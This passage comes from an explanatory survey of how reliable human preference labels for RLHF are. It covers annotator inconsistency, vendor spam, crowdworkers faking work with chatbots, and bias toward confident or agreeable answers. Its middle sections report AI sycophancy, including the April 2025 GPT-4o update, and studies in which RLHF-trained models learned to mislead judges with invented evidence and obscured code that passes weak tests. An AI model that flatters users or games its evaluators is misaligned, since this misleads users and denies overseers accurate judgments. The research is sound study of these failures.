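Repeating items is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. For 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to the $5,000 cost. About 300 repeats would usually be enough to tell the first situation in the table from the third. Testing for sensitivity to wording costs more because somebody has to write versions that differ in words but not in meaning, which is hard to do, as the reactor prompts show.

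A noise model has more trouble with systematic errors. If every annotator sees only the second reactor prompt, the data don't show that different wording would have raised the average by 15 points, and adding parameters to the model can't supply that information.

### Filtering and minority views

However, filters that compare annotators with the majority can remove unpopular opinions. A filter that compares annotators with their own earlier answers to the same items avoids this, because a person who firmly holds a minority view gives the same answer each time. Repeating items is much safer for minority views than using the inconsistency ratio, which tends to remove permissive annotators whether or not they contradict themselves.

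Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, politics, education and other traits hardly predicted a person's ratio, so their filter probably wouldn't exclude an entire demographic group. It might still exclude people with minority views about harm, since they don't necessarily belong to a demographic minority.

Kirk and colleagues show that an average can hide this kind of loss. They simulated letting different groups of PRISM's American participants choose one language model for everybody. Groups of 100 white participants tended to choose models with a higher average rating across the whole population than representative groups of 100 did, but non-white participants were worse off. No model was the favourite in more than 45% of the opening turns in which it appeared.

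It may be better to filter out individual labels than to discard all of an erratic annotator's labels, which would waste good data. In PluriHarms, the ratio varied more between themes than between annotators, so someone who is erratic about financial advice may be consistent about violence. Fatigue can also make a careful annotator erratic late in a session.

Nobody has shown that any of this filtering produces a better reward model. Ghafouri and colleagues leave that question open. OpenAI's summarization project gives some reason for doubt, since leaving out the annotators who agreed least with the researchers didn't improve its reward model. However, that filter compared annotators with other people rather than with their own earlier answers. A fair test would collect repeated choices between answers, train one reward model on all the labels and another without the self-contradictory ones,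 and compare the two models on pairs that people judge the same way twice.

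## Annotators who prefer convincing wrong answers

Asking annotators to judge the same pair of answers twice exposes those who have no settled view, but it doesn't catch someone who twice picks a confident answer that contains a false date. A careful annotator may well do this if checking the date takes longer than the job allows, and colleagues with the same time limit will tend to pick the same answer.

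### Confidence and factual errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) examined what an overall quality score leaves out. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by language models. One group of annotators marked each text for ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. Another group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by their own standards.

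The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusals lowered it the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A model trained on such scores would therefore be penalized more for declining to answer than for making something up.

Annotators also reported errors that probably weren't there. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them a text that a model had written for a different request. Such texts are irrelevant but no more likely to be false, yet annotators marked more factual errors in them. The researchers suspect that people form a general impression first, which then influences their answers to specific questions.

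For a second experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to make the models write assertively or cautiously, and in complex or simple language. Annotators marked errors in 1,500 of these texts, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of them themselves. Annotators missed factual errors in general, and more in the assertive texts. The cautious texts had fewer factual errors than texts written without instructions about tone, probably because they were shorter and claimed less, but annotators thought the cautious texts had more.

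Complex language didn't mislead annotators in the same way. Their estimates of factual errors hardly changed with complexity, although the researchers found fewer errors in the complex texts.

The researchers knew what they were looking for when they checked for errors themselves, and they don't claim to be unbiased. The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. The researchers excluded refusals from the comparison, so the cautious models may have been judged on easier requests. That could explain part of the drop in real errors, but not why annotators thought errors had increased.

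Scores for overall quality and assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68. This could mean that sounding confident raises the quality score or that good answers tend to sound confident. Llama 2, a Meta model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, but the models differed in many other ways.

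### Answers that agree with the user

Annotators may also favour answers that agree with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants it tested. Sycophancy is the habit of seeking approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user's mistake. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

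To see whether preference labels encourage this, they took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and how well they matched the user's views. The researchers then fitted

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if neither does. Each α is that feature's weight, inferred from the labels. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with weighted, named features in place of a reward model's scores. It predicted 71.3% of held-out labels, about as many as Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter reward model.

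Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer annotators preferred, though authoritativeness did better in some variations. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points.

Agreeing with the user is often correct, so a preference for agreement isn't necessarily a bias. To distinguish a bias toward agreement from a preference for correct answers, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a program built on Gemini 3 Flash. It rated the validity of each claim a user made and placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On 299 test examples, the program matched the majority verdict of three researchers 92% of the time.

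They applied it to Anthropic's data and two other datasets. Chatbot Arena collects votes from members of the public who compare answers to their own prompts. Community Alignment has annotators from five countries and aims to capture different values. In the table, each gap is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable:

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap when a factual claim was valid | Gap when a moral or personal claim was invalid |
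|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In the remaining pairs, both answers were equally agreeable. Without these ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the simple explanation, that people reward flattery and models learn it, is too broad. Much of the preference for agreement comes from cases where the user was right. But a reward model may still learn from those cases that agreement is good in general. The large gap for invalid moral and personal claims in Chatbot Arena also fits the simple explanation well. Voters there judge replies to their own messages, so they have more reason to enjoy agreement than an annotator reading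 a stranger's conversation.

Sharma and colleagues also deliberately tested cases where the user was wrong. They compiled 266 misconceptions, and one of the hardest was that waking a sleepwalker is dangerous. For each misconception, a language model wrote one paragraph defending it and another correcting it. Five annotators without internet access chose between the two. They usually preferred the correction, but less often as the misconceptions became harder.

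The mistaken belief was someone else's, so flattery can't explain the annotators' mistakes. The experiment measures how well they resist a persuasive argument on a subject they may not know. To make the arguments as strong as they could, the researchers told the model to deceive people subtly and used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts. They don't describe giving the corrections the same advantage. Some of the misconceptions are also debatable. The hardest group includes the claim that junk food has made human diets worse, and the researchers acknowledge that some of their statements may be true.

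The reward model used to train Claude 2, which learned partly from human judgments, made similar mistakes. It scored the defence of the misconception above a good correction in 45% of the hardest cases, and above a bare "I don't think that's right" 95% of the time.

The researchers then used this reward model to select from 4,096 answers by a model instructed to deceive. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected answers supported the false belief. A perfect judge of truth would have reduced this to about 25%, so truthful answers were often available but the reward model did not select them.

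### Training a model to win approval

Both experiments so far used answers that people had deliberately made confident or deceptive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examines whether RLHF produces such answers even when no one asks for them.

The researchers chose two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 annotators through Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to decide within three minutes which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a short program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The students could write tests and run the program. Annotators in both tasks earned more money for correct judgments.

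The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with three rewards. For the story questions, one reward model learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and another from general preferences in Chatbot Arena. For the programs, no suitable set of human judgments existed. Annotators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available.

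Annotators then judged answers to 250 questions per task from the models before and after training, without knowing which was which:

| Reward | Change in approval | Judgments that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
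| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely improved. The last column covers only questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, so it doesn't depend on which questions became easier. With the first reward, annotators ended up wrong more than half the time.

The annotators tried at least as hard on programs from the trained model, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of individual annotators, depending on the reward used in training, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so a few gullible people can't account for the result.

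Before training, the story model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, and annotators noticed. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions, which made errors harder to see. One of its programs passed every test the annotator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The model's program for the same problem before training passed 58.3% of them, but its mistake was easy to find.

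### Doubts about the training

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reviews the code and attributes many of these results to serious bugs. In the story task, the reward model scored each argument without access to the story, so it could reward only plausibility. The story given to the model being trained was usually cut so short that it lacked the information needed to answer. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and training pushed it towards plausible arguments instead.

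Chandna and colleagues corrected the problems in one experiment and found no support for the original claim. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they didn't repeat the other experiments.

Another reason for caution about the programming result is that the models were rewarded for passing two easy tests, so it is not surprising that their programs passed easy tests and failed hard ones. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less. This suggests that faulty rewards caused the problem, whether the faults came from human judgment or the experiment's design.

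The study is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. It is better evidence about annotators, because 45 reasonably skilled people with a financial incentive to be right were often misled, regardless of how the models learned to mislead them.

Their time limits matter, though. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, and most people would need about 15 minutes to read one. In three minutes, an annotator could look for a sentence that supported the model's argument but couldn't check the argument against the whole story. A more capable model would get these questions right more often, but might also be more convincing when wrong. No one seems to have repeated the human part of the study with a current model.

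### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A click is a kind of label, but the person giving it has no guidelines or training and often has a personal stake in the answer. The update also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and gave it newer data.

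OpenAI's automated tests looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, mostly in its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk before but had no test for it in its launch process. It launched the update because it gave the good test results more weight than the testers' vague unease.

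By Sunday, OpenAI saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that free users already had the old version back and that paying users would get it later that day (The Decoder, 2025).

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. On 2 May, OpenAI gave a more cautious explanation: several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have made the model more sycophantic in combination. Its early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

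These accounts establish that OpenAI trained an update on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, that users in a test liked it, and that the company later judged it bad enough to withdraw. They don't establish how much of the change came from the thumbs data, because OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with an otherwise identical update trained without that data, say how much weight the data had, or give measurements of sycophancy before and after.

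Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found a broad effect in their own tests, where placing a matching profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, with no further training. This result makes it harder to attribute GPT-4o's sycophancy entirely to the feedback buttons, though it doesn't show what happened inside that model.

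The A/B test is the most useful part of the case for anyone collecting labels. It measured whether people liked the answers, and they did. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to consider stopping a launch over behaviour problems, even when user metrics look good.

### Why the usual checks miss these errors

Adding annotators and taking a majority vote helps only when most people see the mistake. It would improve the labels on the easier misconceptions that Sharma and colleagues tested, but could worsen the labels on any that fool most annotators, because the vote reinforces a shared error.

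Gold items mostly test whether people are paying attention. Hosking and colleagues' annotators gave lower ratings to texts written for a different request more than 97% of the time, but they still missed factual errors. A gold item could reveal this weakness only if it contained a well-written mistake that the project's managers knew about.

Agreement checks can make labels look better than they are. Hosking and colleagues measured agreement on factual errors with Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected score, and got 0.64, which they considered good. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, two people's verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with the truth. If people had made mistakes independently, their verdicts would have correlated at about 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.24. Much of their agreement therefore came from something other than correctness, probably the similar, simple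 tests they ran.

### Experts with enough time

Hiring experts as annotators helps only if they have time to use their expertise. In McAleese and colleagues' study, OpenAI contractors with a median of five years' Python experience caught fewer bugs than critic models did. The contractors could run the code and look things up, and typically took about 50 minutes per answer. The researchers thought they missed bugs mainly because their reviews were short and, to a lesser extent, because they didn't know particular software libraries well enough and some bugs were hard to find.

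At that pace, one review for each of the 33,000 prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model would take 27,500 hours. A developer could limit such reviews to answers that look risky, but convincing errors are the least likely to look that way.

The gain from using experts is harder to measure. Hosking and colleagues found errors that their annotators missed, but none of these studies compared a model trained on experts' labels with one trained on ordinary annotators' labels for the same pairs.

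### Critiques written by a model

McAleese and colleagues' critic, CriticGPT, can save annotators effort, because confirming a suspected mistake is usually easier than finding one.

To train it, contractors edited subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one as if they had caught it in a review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Other critiques of the same code could then be compared on whether they found the known bug. A labelling project could use the same technique to produce harder gold items, although planted bugs differ from the ones models make naturally.

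On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the critic model's critiques to those written by people 63% of the time. When the critic reported a problem in a "flawless" ChatGPT training answer, a person shown the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second annotator rated a "flawless" answer similarly badly only 6% of the time.

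The critic doesn't account for all of that difference. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem, and these were probably worse than average already. Some annotators may also have accepted a critique because it sounded right, a risk with any model suggestion. In the other 76% of cases, the critique led to no substantial reduction, so annotators would spend much of their time on minor or imaginary problems.

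A bug the critic invents is itself a convincing wrong answer. The researchers could adjust the length of the critic's lists, and longer lists included more real bugs but also more false ones. They don't know which balance between the two produces the best labels. Even contractors working with critics reported more false problems than contractors working alone.

McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether training on the improved labels produces a better policy, because it would have cost too much. They warn that critics could remove some human biases while adding consistent biases of their own. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found such a bias in a related setting, where language models, not people, scored the answers. A small model trained against scoring instructions that emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models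 trained against instructions that played those values down. The researchers had picked the values most likely to cause this. Randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

### Splitting answers into claims

Another approach still has people judge the answers but changes what they read. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that uses GPT-4 to break two long answers into short claims, each with one piece of information. The interface shows the claims in two columns, with less relevant ones in lighter grey and lines connecting claims about the same point, so annotators can see where the answers differ without holding both in memory. They can still read the original text.

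They tested it with 160 people, who each compared five pairs with the new interface and five with an ordinary one. Accuracy rose from 61.6% to 66.3%, and comparisons took 18 seconds longer on average. Among people who weren't completely certain of their choices, the gain was 6.4 percentage points.

If the remaining errors are random, the 1/(1 − 2e)² rule implies that labels that are right 66.3% of the time carry about twice as much information as labels that are right 61.6% of the time. The extra 18 seconds would be worth spending whenever an ordinary comparison takes more than about 19 seconds. But the result is only moderately strong (p = 0.03) and comes from ten conversations, so the true gain could be much smaller.

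"Accuracy" here means agreement with the labels in Anthropic's dataset, so part of the gain could come from matching the original annotators' biases more often.

Shi and colleagues also removed questions that needed specialist knowledge, such as how a rock turns into a crystal, and pairs in which one answer was much longer than the other. This made the comparison fairer but excluded the cases in which style and ignorance mislead annotators most. They consider the interface unsuitable for judging tone, coherence or style, and some participants found it distracting for simple questions. A list of short claims may make a false date sound somewhat less certain, but the annotator still has to look it up.

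## Contract annotation: pay, incentives and faked work

Looking up a date can take a few minutes, and an annotator paid by the task earns nothing extra for that time. The developer may never find out whether the annotator looked it up, because many developers buy labels from outside companies, called vendors, which hire and supervise the annotators.

### From the developer to the annotator and back

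Suppose a developer wants people to compare two answers about whether two medicines are safe to take together. It sends a vendor the answers, the guidelines and a requirement that annotators have a pharmacy degree. The vendor offers the task on its platform, a freelancer picks answer B, and one of the vendor's reviewers approves the work. The developer gets back a file recording that choice.

A developer that hires annotators through a vendor gives up some control, starting with recruitment. It can ask for pharmacists, but it has to trust the vendor to check their degrees. The annotators then work from the guidelines without direct contact with the people who wrote them. OpenAI's researchers answered their InstructGPT annotators' questions in a shared chat room, whereas a vendor's reviewer may have to guess what the developer wanted.

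Most of the information about how a label was made is lost before it reaches the developer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) points out that the datasets available for analysis usually contain the prompts, answers and choices, and often the times of the choices. They don't reliably identify the annotators, and they usually leave out workload, breaks and earlier tasks. Developers also mix each annotator's labels with many other people's, and often with AI-generated ones. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that this mixing makes it nearly impossible to trace a fault in the finished model to a particular annotator.

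Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite press reports of vendors charging developers far more than they pay annotators. A high price for labels therefore doesn't mean that annotators are paid enough to spend longer on each one.

### Spam on a Scale AI project for Google

Scale AI, which supplied annotators for OpenAI's early RLHF projects, later ran a project for Google called Bulba Experts. In 2025, Inc. magazine published an investigation of the project based on internal documents and interviews with former contractors. Landymore summarises the findings in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, for the news site Futurism.

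The project called for experts in the relevant fields, but according to the documents it filled with spam between March 2023 and April 2024. Landymore calls this 11 months, although the dates are at least a year apart. The documents describe the spam as gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes", presumably explanations written by a chatbot. Memos and guidelines told staff to turn away or remove contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela.

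Former contractors told Inc. that many spammers still got paid because there were too few people to catch them. A former queue manager, who reviewed and approved contributors' work, said that nobody verified degrees or did background checks, and that the team assigning contributors to projects had once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's team. Landymore cites no documents for these claims.

A Scale spokesperson told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies. The company said the documents showed it had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before customers received anything.

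That reply is compatible with the documents, since Scale may have had a serious spam problem and still removed most of the spam before delivery. The effect on Google's models depends on how many bad labels reached Google, and Landymore gives no figure. He speculates that the spam may explain mistakes in Google's AI-written search summaries.

Removing people by country is a crude remedy. It excludes honest annotators along with spammers, and it narrows the range of people whose preferences are in the data. Some spammers also reportedly came back by using a VPN, which hides where a person is connecting from.

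TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* summarises a Business Insider investigation into Scale's document security. The investigation found that anyone with the link could open 85 project documents, including at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google projects. Anyone could also edit some of the files, which put label quality at risk as well as secrecy, because a stranger could change what annotators were told to reward. Other files listed workers under categories such as "high quality" and "cheating", and recorded that some had been banned by mistake.

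In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14 billion and hired its founder. Google and Scale then stopped working together, and OpenAI was winding down its work with Scale within days, according to *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025). The timing suggests that these breaks had more to do with the change of ownership than with the spam. A developer that switches vendors probably loses much of what it has learned about which annotators are reliable, because the old vendor keeps the records.

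### Annotators who let ChatGPT write

Chatbots make faking easier, since their text looks like careful work. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, tried to measure how often workers on Mechanical Turk faked work this way. Around 1 June 2023, they had 44 workers condense medical abstracts from about 400 words to about 100. Each summary paid $1 and should have taken about four minutes, which comes to $15 an hour. A worker who used ChatGPT and finished in one minute would earn $60 an hour.

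Ready-made detectors did badly on such summaries. GPTZero, for example, recognised only six of ten that the researchers had produced with ChatGPT. They therefore trained their own classifier on the original abstracts, 128 human-written summaries from a study that predated ChatGPT, and 320 summaries from ChatGPT. It correctly classified about 99% of the summaries held back from training.

The classifier flagged 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as machine-written at a probability threshold of 50%, and 15 (33%) at a threshold of 98%. With so few summaries, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 13 to 15 percentage points.

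Records of what workers typed and pasted partly support the estimate. Workers had pasted text into 41 of the summaries, but some had only copied phrases from the abstract. Thirteen of the pasted summaries shared little text with the abstract, and the classifier flagged ten of these at the stricter setting. It flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed in full, but a classifier that wrongly flagged 20% of human writing would still flag none of five about a third of the time.

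Veselovsky and colleagues chose this task partly because it is laborious for people and easy for a language model, so the share may be lower on other tasks. They also studied writing, while a preference label is a single click that leaves no text to examine. Their result therefore doesn't show how often annotators ask a chatbot which answer is better.

If annotators use a chatbot to choose their labels, the developer pays for human preferences but gets a model's. The usual checks might even show better results, because annotators who consult the same chatbot would tend to agree with one another. Their labels would also share any bias the chatbot has.

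### What detection caught in 2025

By 2025 the problem was much worse on some platforms than on others. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones in July and August 2025 on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, a platform aimed at academic research. They suspected participants who copied a question and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted something for every open-ended question, or who admitted to using AI.

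These rules flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. Participants again earned $15 an hour, and all had approval rates above 98% for past work, so decent pay and a good record on the platform were not enough to prevent the problem.

Nobody knows how many of the flagged people used a model, since a person might draft answers in a word processor and paste them in. But 39% of the Mechanical Turk participants said they had used AI, after being told that the answer wouldn't affect their pay. Also, 41% connected from closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific, so some may have been working together. The tasks and detection methods differed from those of Veselovsky and colleagues, so the jump from their 33–46% isn't evidence of a trend.

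Some of the most revealing questions were unrelated to drones. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected participants named a scientist, including six who named Alan Turing. Only one of the other 153 participants named a scientist. Completion time did not help distinguish the two groups. Suspected participants took about ten minutes and the others about six, but that difference could be due to chance.

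Participants suspected of using a model also did worse on a multiple-choice question testing whether they understood the survey: 67% answered correctly, compared with 91% of the others. Current chatbots answered the question correctly. Xu and Malkin think that some people had a model write their open-ended answers but clicked through the multiple-choice questions without reading them. If people did the same when comparing chatbot answers, their preference labels would contain more random error than bias from a model.

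Attempts to prevent model use had mixed results. On Prolific, the rules flagged nobody in a group of 50 who were asked not to use AI, but they had flagged only four people without the request, so the difference could be chance. On Mechanical Turk, the researchers blocked copying and pasting for another 51 people. Suspected use fell but was still at least 27.5%, and 29.4% of the responses were now useless in a different way. One person, for example, answered a question about data policy with "traffic jam". In addition, 13.7% of the responses arrived without any keystroke records, probably because people had tampered with the page.

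No participant appeared to use an AI agent that can fill in web pages by itself. When Xu and Malkin tried such agents from three companies, the agents often identified themselves as AI or declined to answer surveys meant for people. A vendor can't count on that, because a dishonest annotator could look for an agent without such restrictions.

Many researchers still spot model-written answers by reading them. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers, and 44 of the 100 who had paid crowdworkers for free text said they had seen model-written responses. Most of the 44 recognised the style, and only five used automated detectors. Among researchers with more than five years of experience, 60% had seen such responses, so some less experienced researchers had probably missed them.

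### Why an expert can't easily check close pairs

Careful reading takes effort, but the developer sees only the label, so an annotator can read less carefully without the developer seeing it. Faking is the extreme case of this ordinary problem. Economists call it a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) for work whose quality it can't observe directly.

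In Liu and colleagues' model, an annotator judges a share h of the pairs carefully and tosses a coin for the rest. An obvious way to check the work is to have an expert label some of the same pairs and count how often the two agree. But this barely distinguishes careful work from coin tosses on a pair that careful people would split 60–40. An expert and a careful annotator both choose A with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both choose B with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. They therefore agree 52% of the time, compared with 50% for an expert and someone who tosses a coin.

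If p is the probability that a careful annotator prefers A, and q is the same probability for the expert, then

agreement with the expert = (1 + c × h) / 2, where c = 4(p − 0.5)(q − 0.5)

For the 60–40 pair, c is only 0.04. For a pair that careful people would split 95–5, it is 0.81.

Liu and colleagues propose giving annotators some of the same pairs twice instead and comparing the two labels. Suppose that a careful annotator repeats their own choice 95% of the time. Then

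agreement with oneself = (1 + 0.9 × h) / 2

The table compares an annotator who is careful on every pair with one who is careful on half of them. The last column gives roughly how many checked pairs it takes to tell the two annotators apart with a 5% chance of mistaking either for the other.

| Check | Careful on every pair | Careful on half | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, 60–40 pairs | 52% | 51% | 27,000 |
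| Expert, 70–30 pairs | 58% | 54% | 1,700 |
| Expert, 95–5 pairs | 90.5% | 70% | 40 |
| Same annotator again | 95% | 72.5% | 25 |

Real datasets contain both close and clear pairs. Liu and colleagues estimated how many pairs an expert would have to inspect in four public preference datasets, generously assuming that the expert's test could use the true preference probabilities. The expert would have to inspect between 100 and 500 pairs per annotator in three of the datasets, and far fewer in the fourth because most of its pairs had a clear winner.

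If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, a weekly check could mean inspecting several hundred of them. A developer that can afford this could have the experts label the data instead, as Liu and colleagues point out, though someone would still have to check the experts' labels.

### What repeated pairs can miss

Repeats have an advantage only if careful annotators are consistent. If a pair splits 60–40 because each annotator leans only slightly towards A, repeats are as uninformative as the expert. Ghafouri and colleagues give examples of people contradicting themselves, which suggests this can happen, but nobody has measured how often it does with preference labels.

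Liu and colleagues also model careless annotators as choosing at random, which is the kind of carelessness that repeating a comparison catches best. Repeats miss an annotator who always picks the longer answer, and one who asks a chatbot, if the chatbot gives the same verdict both times. Swapping the order of the two answers exposes someone who always clicks on the left, but not someone who goes by length. An expert is more useful here, because an annotator who goes by length will disagree with the expert whenever the shorter answer is clearly better. It therefore makes sense to combine repeats with expert checks on pairs where one answer is clearly better.

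Another simplification is the assumption that annotators take equal care with every pair. Given the table, they have a reason to take less care with close pairs, which require the most effort to judge and are where an expert is least likely to notice a random guess. An annotator who reads only enough to spot obvious winners and guesses on the rest would do well on any check made up of clear pairs. Repeating pairs would expose the guessing only if some of the repeated pairs were close.

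### Bonuses and proportional pay

A vendor can tie pay to such a check by offering a bonus to everyone who passes, or by raising pay in proportion to the share of repeats that match. Liu and colleagues compare both with an ideal in which the developer can see exactly how careful each annotator is. With n checked pairs, the developer's loss relative to that ideal shrinks in proportion to

- 1/√(n log n) with a bonus
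- 1/n with proportional pay

Increasing the number of checks from 100 to 400 cuts the loss to 25% of its original size under proportional pay, but only to about 44% with a bonus.

The difference comes from risk. Suppose an annotator repeats 25 pairs a week and earns the bonus if they contradict themselves no more than three times. A careful annotator who is consistent 95% of the time will miss the bonus in about 3% of weeks. Over 50 weeks, the chance of losing at least one bonus is about 80%. Under proportional pay, one more contradiction costs only a twenty-fifth of the variable pay. Annotators who dislike uncertain income will accept the bonus scheme only if the developer pays them more. If annotators didn't mind risk, proportional pay could match the ideal with any number of checks.

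These are mathematical results, supported by simulations with assumed costs and benefits, and a trial with real annotators might turn out differently. The formulas describe how quickly the loss shrinks, not how much money a developer would save.

Paying for consistency could also reduce random error but increase directional error, because the easiest way to be consistent is to follow a simple rule, such as choosing the longer answer. Better incentives also can't make up for missing knowledge or time. Wen and colleagues paid their annotators extra for correct judgments, and many still approved wrong answers.

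### Could strain change what annotators prefer?

Even honest, careful annotators can be exhausted. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that sustained stress changes which answers annotators prefer. They suspect that people under strain favour answers that immediately acknowledge feelings, validate them without conditions and put off practical advice. If many annotators work under the same conditions, their labels could shift in the same direction.

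The two researchers illustrate this with invented numbers. If 20% of labels come from strained annotators, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer, the share of all labels favoring that answer rises by three percentage points. A pair that would have split 50–50 now splits 53–47, and the reward model scores the validating answer 0.12 higher.

Optimization can magnify this small difference. In the ideal solution to the reinforcement-learning problem, a score advantage of r multiplies the odds of an answer over its alternative by e^(r/λ), where λ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. For this difference, the odds rise by 13% when λ = 1 and more than triple when λ = 0.1.

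Shared working conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. In another of their examples, 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and labels within each group have a correlation of 0.1. The average of their labels is then about as precise as an average from 48 independent annotators. Nobody has measured this correlation for RLHF annotators. Lowering the correlation would make the average more precise but wouldn't remove a three-point shift.

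So far this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. The evidence that the work causes lasting strain comes mainly from content moderation and the labelling of harmful material, where people see a lot of violence and abuse with little support. There is much less evidence about people who compare chatbot answers, though some of their prompts also concern self-harm or abuse, and some of these workers may alternate between the two kinds of work.

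The paper, dated 30 September 2026, reports no results. Its planned pilot would give 200 prompts to three successive versions of Tulu 3, an openly released language model, and measure features such as how early an answer offers validation. The pilot would test whether the measurements are reliable and detect differences between the versions. It couldn't show that human strain caused any difference, especially because GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for Tulu 3's newly generated comparisons.

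The most direct prediction is that annotators' preference for validating answers grows as they see more distressing material. Testing this requires records of what each annotator saw and chose over time, and a way to separate the effect of exposure from the effect of changes in the tasks. Vendors and developers may have these records, but outside researchers usually don't.

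## Labels curated by people and models together: HelpSteer and Skywork-Reward-V2

Nvidia also bought preference labels from Scale AI, but it published them along with the guidelines and a record of how much work it discarded. Its HelpSteer datasets rely on human annotators throughout. Skywork AI, a company that releases open reward models, had language models sort through 40 million pairs while people checked a small part. Reward models from both projects topped public rankings when they came out.

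### Several annotators for every answer

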